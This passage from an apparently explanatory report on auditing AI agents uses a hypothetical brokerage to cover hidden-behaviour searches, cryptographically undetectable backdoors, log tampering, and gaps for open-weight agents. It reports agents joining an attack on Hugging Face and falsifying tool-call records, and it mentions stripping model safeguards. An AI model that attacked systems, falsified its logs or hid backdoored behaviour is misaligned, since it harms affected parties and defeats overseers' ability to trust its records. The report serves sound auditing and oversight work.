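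The white-box tools, however, had only a limited trial. The SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools gave the agent results from 50 fixed, general prompts, and it couldn't apply them to its own questions. If a model favours a fund company only when someone mentions an inheritance, its activations on a general question may contain nothing unusual. A human auditor with the weights would inspect the activations from the suspicious conversation.

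Still, the results suggest that seeing inside a model doesn't make hidden behaviour easy to find. The team trained the models to withstand questioning but did not disguise their activations, which should have favoured the white-box tools. In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter called this a meaningful negative result for auditing with interpretability. Another agreed about today's tools but expected that much better, undiscovered ones exist, which the benchmark can't confirm or rule out.

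The success of black-box methods also depends on how much the model's output reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that handle clinical questions. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it (a correlation of 0.79). A bias that never appeared in the written reasoning would be much harder to find this way.

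Some newer methods use the weights for further training. An *introspection adapter* is a small add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), an agent with this tool identified 59% of the AuditBench behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method tested. These rates come from separate runs, so they aren't comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that access to the weights can help even if reading activations doesn't.

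Casper and colleagues are right that auditors should have access to the weights, because an auditor with the weights can also use every black-box tool. AuditBench shows that, for now, much of the benefit may come from prompting the model freely. If the developer refuses to share the weights, the brokerage's auditor should at least ask for unrestricted prompting.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

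Some hidden behaviours may remain undetectable even with better tools. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular kind of input, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to know whether its classifier, a model that approves or refuses loans, has a backdoor. The bank paid a dishonest company to train the classifier, and the company kept a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

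The paper gives "undetectable" a precise meaning. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. A detector $D$ is any program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a practical amount of time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is so small that it makes no practical difference. (Strictly, the running time may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, while the difference must shrink faster than one over any polynomial.) In other words, the detector raises the alarm about as often for a clean classifier as for a compromised one.

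Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the detector can see and which models they cover.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector can do | Send inputs and see outputs | Examine all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer |
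| What must be true | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden pattern in random data, are too hard to solve in practice |
| What follows | Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ | Nobody can feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. Both results also require the dishonest party to control the training or the finished model. They show that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but a careless attacker may well leave one that an auditor can find.

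Today's language models are *transformers*, a much more complicated design than the two simple types in the white-box result. Kaneko (2026) reports in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that nobody without the key can feasibly trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. This is weaker than undetectability, because an auditor might still notice something strange in the weights.

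Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They proved that the defender can do this if the attacker has to choose from a class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also proved that the defender can't do this for functions in general, assuming that a very strong form of code scrambling is possible.

Kaneko's own result is more reassuring. It concerns attackers who can only *poison* the training data, that is, add examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. If this training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by the same training procedure. So the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

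Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule was learnable, the attackers' models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a hard cryptographic rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

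But the defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, and an auditor searching a model for the first time usually has none. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. It provided good enough examples for triggers made of a few phrases, but usually not for triggers that required ten phrases together. Kaneko also ran the search knowing exactly what the backdoor would make the model say, which an auditor wouldn't know.

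For the brokerage, the result limits what an outsider could do by slipping text into the developer's training data, but not what a dishonest developer could do by changing the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had trained the model honestly, but it would also have to prove that its random numbers were really random. Further training by the client may not remove a backdoor, because some of those that Goldwasser and colleagues describe survive it.

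### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose the auditor searches the brokerage's model and finds no hidden behaviour. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has one, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would have found it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

If $q$ is 10% and $s$ is 58%, which is the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls to 4.5%. If $s$ is 22%, which is the average for the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8%. For a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, $s$ is practically zero and the probability stays at 10%.

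Nobody knows $s$ for a real model. The rates in AuditBench come from 14 behaviours that researchers chose and planted with brief extra training, and that they knew how to score. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so a behaviour that arose gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with ones that arise naturally.

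The rates could also be too low, because a model that hardly shows its planted behaviour gives an auditor little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did.

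*Pando* (2026) argues that if a method struggles to find planted behaviours in a simplified test, it is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. A method that succeeds in the test may still fail on a real model.

AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and always made up to ten guesses. An auditor of a real model must be able to conclude that it has no hidden behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues' game is closer to a real audit because it included two harmless models, although the auditor still gave them some chance of being saboteurs.

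The brokerage's auditor could ask the developer to run a similar game on the rented model by planting behaviours in some copies and leaving others clean. This would test the search on the rented model itself, but a useful estimate of the miss rate would take many copies. If the auditor finds three planted behaviours out of three, a miss rate as high as 63% is still plausible, because $(1-0.63)^3$ is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the auditor would have to find 29 out of 29, and even then the figure would apply only to behaviours like the planted ones.

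The audit certificate should therefore describe the search and not declare the model free of hidden behaviour. It should list the auditor's access, the methods and time spent, and how many planted behaviours the same methods found and missed in a trial. If the auditor ran no trial, the certificate should list the miss rate as unknown.

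## Checking tools, memory and later changes

An auditor who has read the prompt, tested the agent and searched the weights may still know little about the rest of the scaffold. Changes there can alter the agent's behavior even if the weights and prompt stay the same.

### Four changes to the brokerage's agent

Suppose a client who needs her money back in two years asks the brokerage's agent to put $5,000 into a cheap global share fund. On the day of the audit, the agent warns her that shares may have fallen by then, suggests the cheapest fund that matches her request, and buys it once she confirms. Each row of the table changes one thing about this example.

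| Part | On the day of the audit | Later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The fund search lists the cheapest funds first | It lists the funds that earn the brokerage most first | The agent suggests a dearer fund, because it tends to pick the first result |
| Permission | The order tool rejects any order the client hasn't confirmed | The tool accepts any order under $10,000 | If the model forgets to ask, the purchase goes through |
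| Stored memory | A note gives the client's two-year deadline | Another note has overwritten it | The agent gives no warning |
| Retrieved document | A fund's fact sheet states its 0.9% fee | The new fact sheet leaves out the fee | The agent may present the fund as cheap |

The approved weights and prompt are running in every row, so a signed attestation of those files would still be valid.

Such changes don't require bad intent. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite research in which an agent that served several users from a shared store applied one user's information to another, with no attacker involved. They also scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found an add-on that told the agent to edit its long-term memory file, a change that can affect every later session.

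For the permission row, an auditor can also get stronger evidence by reading the order tool, which is ordinary code. The brokerage's 2,000 clean tests couldn't rule out unconfirmed orders. But if the tool rejects every order without a confirmation from the client's own app, the model can't place an unconfirmed order through it, whatever the model writes. The auditor still has to check that the agent has no other way to place orders, such as a second tool or a stored password. The auditor also has to check the confirmation screen, since a client can confirm an order that the agent has described misleadingly.

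Few operators publish evidence about this part of an agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that developers had published safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Leon Staufer, who led the index, said that critical behaviours "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself".

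### What the log has to contain

If a client complains about an order, the auditor has to work out what happened from the agent's log. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What to measure | A failure at the brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of necessary details each entry keeps | The log shows a fund search but not its results |
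| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows | The log shows an order but not the two rejected attempts before it |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent break a rule? | The share of rules that the log is detailed enough to decide | The log doesn't record clients' confirmations |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action? | The share of actions that the auditor can trace back to whoever started them | The log names the order tool but not the second agent that requested the order |
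| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the log? | The strength of its protection, from level 0 to level 3 | Staff can edit old entries |

A log can have an entry for every relevant action an agent takes and still lack the details needed to reconstruct any of them. Suppose reconstructing an action requires five details: the tool, its input, its result, the time and the client's approval. A log that records only the tool and the time for each action covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the required details.

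Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no log entry contains, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. The brokerage's third claim is about confirmations, so a log without them could neither support nor refute it. The proof covers rules that a program can check, but deciding whether a fund was in the client's interest still requires judgment, even with a perfect log.

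To reconstruct an order, the auditor needs:

- the model version, the run-time settings, and the system prompt and tool descriptions then in force
- everything the model read, including stored notes and copies of retrieved documents as they were at the time
- everything the model wrote
- the input and full result of every tool call
- the permissions and account the agent used
- every approval, refusal and retry, with the text the client saw before confirming
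- the person who started the task, and every agent that passed it on
- the time of each step.

These records contain clients' financial details, so the brokerage also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy but don't resolve it.

Recording tool calls need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before the call runs. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records show which component made a call but only part of the chain of requests behind it. Some of them built Aegis, and they call for independent replication.

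### Protecting the log

At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry $r_i$ has a hash that also depends on the previous one,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Level 3 adds digital signatures.

Even level 3 may not be enough if the brokerage holds the signing key, because it could rewrite the log, recompute the hashes and sign the new version. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore calls for an outside witness to the log's hashes. If the auditor receives the latest hash every day, the brokerage can't rewrite earlier entries without the auditor noticing. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but not protection against tampering.

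A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit. Anyone could have correctly signed a hash of such a reading, but the hash would have covered only the beginning of the content. If the brokerage logs only the first 20 results of a fund search, it should therefore record that limit in the log, or the auditor may conclude that the agent never saw a cheaper fund.

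### What a scan of the code can show

The auditor can look for some of these weaknesses before anyone uses the agent. Nian and colleagues report using a scanner called Agent Audit on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit reads the code without running it and traces where data can go. For example, it reports a finding if text written by a model could reach a command that deletes files without being checked on the way.

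The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them classed as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are useful to an auditor because each one points to code that someone can inspect and repair.

The total of 617 findings is a poor measure of how unsafe the projects are. Only 134 of them were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, it produced 680 raw findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. That rate may not apply to the other six projects, but it is a good reason not to assume that every finding is a flaw.

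The scan also doesn't measure auditability directly. Nian and colleagues use security as a proxy, reasoning that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scan can't show whether an attacker has used a weakness, what an agent did in the past or whether its log was complete. It would also have missed the brokerage's re-sorted fund list, because sorting funds by revenue isn't a security flaw.

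### How an audit lapses

An audit describes the agent as it was when the auditor examined it, and the description can go out of date within a day. Neumann and colleagues collected edits to the published system prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" function from a single week in July 2025:

- **9 July:** xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.
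- **12 July:** It added an instruction that a response could be politically incorrect if it was well substantiated.
- **15 July:** It deleted an instruction that allowed vulgarity and gave Grok a dry sense of humour. It also told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Elon Musk or xAI.

An auditor who compared the prompts of 8 July and 13 July would have found a similar rule about political incorrectness in both, and wouldn't have known that it was missing for three days in between. There may have been other edits, because Willison found a gap in the published history.

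An audit can also become outdated even if the operator changes nothing. The developer may update the model, a fund company may rewrite a fact sheet, and the agent's memory grows with every conversation. Nian and colleagues attribute many failures of deployed agents to changes in tools, outside services, add-ons and human approvals. Version numbers don't reflect all of these changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a safety package can load fewer rules while keeping the same name and version, so the auditor should record which rules were loaded.

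### Which changes need a new check

The brokerage can't pay for a full audit every time the agent saves a note. A reasonable rule is to require a new check when a change could affect the agent's permissions, its instructions or how it chooses between funds. The table applies this rule to the brokerage.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | Repeat the conduct tests and the search for hidden behaviour |
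| New instruction about recommendations, fees or orders, in the prompt or a tool description | Read the new text and repeat the affected tests |
| New tool, wider permission or higher order limit | Inspect the code and try to place an unconfirmed order |
| Different ranking of funds, or a new source of documents | Repeat the matched tests of the brokerage's funds against outside funds |
| New rules for saving or sharing memory | Plant false notes, and check whether one client's notes reach another |
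| Different temperature or other run-time setting | Repeat a sample of the conduct tests |
| Serious complaint, or an unexplained jump in sales of the brokerage's funds | Investigate the log, then repeat the affected tests |
| Spelling correction in the prompt | Log both versions and run a short automatic test, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers |
| New prices, or an ordinary note about one client | Log entry only |
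| Change to the app's colours | Log entry only |

Each retest should compare the agent with the version the auditor approved, not just with the previous version. Suppose ten successive edits each made the agent recommend the brokerage's funds one percentage point more often. The earlier prompt tests had a seven-point margin of error, so each new version would probably pass a comparison with the one before, but a comparison with the approved version would probably reveal the ten-point shift.

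The operator shouldn't decide alone which changes are minor. The auditor can agree on the list of minor changes in advance, automatically receive the hash of each new configuration, and inspect a random sample of the changes that the brokerage classed as needing only a log entry.

### When hundreds of agents act together

Checking the records above is manageable for one agent and one order, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much harder it becomes with a large group of agents. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack.

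The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, such as which models took part, what their instructions were and whether they had concealed their actions. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

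At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the wider set on their third visit, and METR significantly revised the report as more data came in. An auditor who accepts an operator's first selection may therefore reach conclusions that the full record doesn't support.

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it. They checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. A log that an agent can alter is weak evidence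 about that agent, so the brokerage should keep its log where the agent has no permission to write to or delete it.

Nobody could have read all this material in the six days the investigators had on site, and AI agents did much of the analysis for them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 of free credits and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could but had to rely heavily on the agents' judgment. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

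METR could not rule out that other models had contributed a small part of the activity, that agents had altered records without leaving a trace, or that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. The agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that an investigation that also covered the root causes could take weeks or months.

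### AI auditors that share the agent's blind spots

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a doubtful choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not repeat the analysis with an unrelated model, so nobody knows whether one would have done better.

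Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: the auditor's independence from the operator, how little technology the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The lowest score becomes the overall grade. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account of events, the audit gets a 0, even though the auditor is legally independent.

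Suppose the agent and an AI auditor each miss a certain kind of fault with probability $p$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 10%, both miss the fault 1% of the time when their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$). When their errors always coincide ($\rho = 1$), both miss it 10% of the time, so adding the auditor doesn't reduce the chance of missing it.

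Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ auditors are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3. Those judges were rating generated text, so the figure may be different for audits.

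The paper's most striking number needs more caution because it was calculated, not measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that an internal team using an auditor from the agent's model family, with ordinary provider logs, would find and report 5.9% of the faults that such an audit could in principle detect. They assumed that 90% of the auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other values they tried gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

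The brokerage's auditor can reduce the problem by using another developer's model to read the conversations and ordinary programs to check any rule that is precise enough. A short program can check that every order follows a confirmation for the same fund and amount. It has none of the model's blind spots, but it depends on the same log and can't find an order that is missing from it. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence at any grade, but they require a named person to sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

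## Why these audits do not cover open-source agents

Anyone can download an open-weight model without asking the developer. This gives them white-box access, so they can examine the model more closely than the brokerage's auditor could examine the rented one. But nobody has a list of all the copies in use or can inspect them all. An auditor can therefore learn a great deal about the published file and still know nothing about the agent a particular person has built with it.

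The word "open" causes part of the confusion. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides AI into components, including training data, source code, weights, system prompts and operational records, and argues that each can be open to a different degree. An *open-source agent* is one whose scaffold anyone can download and run. Its model may be open-weight or closed, and whoever runs the agent usually keeps the prompt and logs private.

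### Three ways to run the same agent

For example, people install OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, on their own computers and choose which model it calls. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a file called SOUL.md contains an OpenClaw agent's lasting values and goals. The owner can edit this file, so two installations of the same version can have quite different instructions.

Suppose one of the brokerage's clients installs OpenClaw to invest her savings and lets it use her account. She is now the agent's operator, because she controls its prompt and scaffold. The table lists who could give an auditor each part of the agent, depending on where its model runs.

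| Model | Weights | System prompt | Scaffold | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's servers | The developer | The client; the developer also receives it with each call | The client | The developer for calls to the model, the client for everything else |
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | The host, whose copy an auditor can compare with the published file | The client; the host also receives it with each call | The client | The host for calls to the model, the client for everything else |
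| Open-weight model on the client's computer | The client alone | The client alone | The client alone | The client alone, if she keeps any |

OpenClaw's public code shows what the client installed but not what she has changed since, so it doesn't solve the problem with the scaffold. A scan of that code, like the one described earlier, has the same limitation.

If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the full text of every call, including the prompt and the results of earlier tool use. The calls are useful evidence, but they don't record what the agent did. For example, when the model outputs a request to buy a fund, the scaffold on the client's computer places the order or fails to. The company learns the outcome only if the scaffold includes it in a later call, and the client could have altered what the scaffold sends.

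### No operator with a duty to open its files

The legal powers over hosted services depend on a company that holds the files and has enforceable duties. The client has the files but no such duties. OpenClaw's developers publish the code but don't run the client's copy, so they don't have her prompt or her agent's memory and logs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models, too, can no longer observe how people use a model or trace misuse to its source once they release the weights.

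The police might seize the client's computer if they suspect a crime, but a seizure, like a lawsuit, comes after the harm, and only if someone has already connected the harm to her.

The client's agent falls outside these audits because a private person runs it, not because its software is open. If the brokerage ran an open-weight model on its own servers, its agent would be easier to audit than the one it rents. The brokerage would then hold the weights as well as the prompt, the scaffold and the logs, and a financial supervisor could get them without a distant developer's cooperation.

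### No single deployed version

The brokerage's auditor could approve one configuration and require a new check whenever it changed. OpenClaw has no single configuration to approve, because each owner chooses a model, add-ons and instructions. Just 20 optional add-ons allow $2^{20}$, or more than a million, combinations, even if nobody edits the prompt. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy a model's weights and run many copies at once. These copies are all the same model, but they can behave differently as agents.

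Auditors usually deal with a large population by inspecting a random sample. But a random sample requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of OpenClaw installations. The auditor could ask for volunteers, but people with something to hide are less likely to come forward. Suppose one installation in 20 has a harmful modification, and the owners of these installations are a tenth as likely to volunteer as other owners. The share of harmful installations among the volunteers would then be

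$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%.$$

An auditor who inspected 300 volunteers' installations would have about a one in five chance of finding no harmful ones. If the 300 installations were chosen at random instead, that chance would be less than one in a million.

### Changes after release

People can also change the model itself. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a test in which reporters removed an open-weight model's safeguards within minutes. An audit that found those safeguards effective would still be accurate for the original file but not for the modified copy.

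Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. If the client fine-tuned a model on her old investment notes to teach it her preferences, she could unknowingly make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

An auditor who could obtain her file, or a trustworthy measurement of it, could use a hash to tell that it differs from the original, but not whether the difference matters. Removing the safeguards changes the hash, but so does compressing the model, which people often do to fit it on their own computer. An auditor who rejected every file that didn't match would therefore reject many harmless copies along with the dangerous ones.

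The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies it doesn't control. If a company finds a fault in a model it hosts, it can replace the model for all its customers at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them after that.

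### The AI Act's exemptions

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open source. The Act separately exempts private use, as shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, which reproduces the text as of June 2026.

| Provision | What it exempts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(10) | People using AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, from the duties of those who deploy it | Professional use |
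| Article 2(12) | AI systems released under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems with transparency duties |
| Article 25(4) | Publishers of open-source tools and components, from a duty to assist makers of high-risk systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Article 53(2) | Developers of open-source models, from keeping technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Models with systemic risk |
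| Article 54(6) | Developers of open-source models based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there | Models with systemic risk |

An agent like OpenClaw could lose the exemption in Article 2(12) because it answers messages, and the exemption excludes systems subject to Article 50's transparency duties, which cover AI systems that interact directly with people. But the main duty would then be to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, not to give an auditor the system prompt. The agent probably isn't high-risk either, for the same reason as the brokerage's agent.

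The private-use exemption probably covers the client too, as long as she invests only her own money. If she ran the agent for paying customers, she would lose the exemption because her activity would become professional.

A model qualifies for Article 53(2) only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer may not charge for this. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) cites Recital 102, which isn't binding but describes open-source licences in similarly broad terms. So a developer that publishes its weights but restricts what users may do with them might not qualify.

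Even an exempt developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for relaxing the rules without requiring openness about datasets, which they consider crucial for accountability. The summary partly answers this criticism, but an auditor looking for the examples that taught a model a hidden behaviour would need the data itself.

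The exemption also removes only two documentation duties. Article 53, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still requires every provider of a general-purpose model to cooperate with the Commission as necessary. The Commission could therefore ask the developer about an exempt model, but the developer could provide information only about the model as released.

Developers of the most capable open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also classify models below this threshold as carrying systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Incidents are hard to report when copies run on other people's computers, because the developer may never hear about them.

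### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

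A modifier may be unable to know or estimate the original model's training compute. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Removing safeguards usually takes far less. An advanced graphics chip can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, so ten minutes of work amounts to

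$$600 \times 10^{15} = 6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Even the lower threshold is about 55,000 times as high. One chip would have to run continuously for more than a year to reach it.

The test suits its main purpose of sparing small developers the paperwork required of a company that trains a model from scratch. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a brief modification can remove a safeguard that took months to develop. A lawyer could argue that removing safeguards from a powerful model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took little computing. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

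Even above the threshold, a modifier generally has to document only the changes and the new training data. That documentation would help an auditor who had already found the modifier, but not one trying to identify someone who had uploaded a modified model anonymously.

### The American review before release

In August 2026, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration hasn't published the framework, so what outsiders know comes from people familiar with it.

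Sources cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) say that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. It reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the White House briefing said that neither condition is clearly defined. Companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

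The omission could help developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. But Nolan also reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The government's review omits open-weight models, even though they seem to need a safety review before release more than closed models do. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model if a problem emerges after release, but a review before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model from being distributed. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that developers should set stricter risk thresholds before releasing open weights, because most controls on use disappear afterwards. Including open-weight models would still leave a large gap, since the government would review the original file and not the client's modified copy.

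### What openness gives auditors

Publishing a model's weights helps auditors. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can then compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, test attacks with the tools that real attackers use, and study the model's internal workings. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that develops open-weight models and therefore has an interest in the argument. But their point is sound, and much of the research on auditing supports it. AuditBench and the tests of hosted services by Gao and colleagues both depended on Llama models that Meta had published.

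Open weights also make tests repeatable. Maier and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed GPT-4o since the original study of sponsored flights. With an open-weight model, they could have kept the file and run the same test again. An auditor can also publish the file's hash so that anyone can check the result on the same weights. But nobody can repeat the model's training without the data and training code, which developers often keep private.

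These benefits apply to the released file. Good results are especially hard to carry over to modified copies, because one change can remove the behaviour that the auditor approved. Faults often carry over better, since many models built on a popular model may inherit its biases or security weaknesses. An audit of the original can therefore warn thousands of users about a problem, but they still need to repeat the relevant test on their own copies, because a later modification may have fixed the fault or made it worse.

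### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

This gap in auditing would matter less if open-weight models were years behind. Estimates of the lag differ. The Irish Times article reported in May 2026 that open models had historically taken six to twelve months to narrow the gap with closed models. Nobel and colleagues write that open models often lag by less than six months, but the November 2024 Epoch AI report they cite found lags of 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. None of these figures measures the lag at the end of 2026.

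More recent reporting suggests that open-weight models remain close behind. Nolan describes releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that researchers think China's use of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States, though that gap is between countries, not between open and closed models.

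If open-weight models still trail closed ones by six to twelve months, then sometime between July and the following January an open-weight model could match a closed model released in January. By then, auditors might have spent months examining the closed model, its training and its developer's safeguards, but they would not learn from that work how people were using the open-weight model.

Running a powerful model at home also requires suitable hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues expect misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Most private users who want a model of that size will rent it from a host.

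If the client connects OpenClaw to a closed model through its developer's service, she can use the newest model on sale instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. The developer controls the weights and can close her account, but no auditor has checked the agent she has built around the model.

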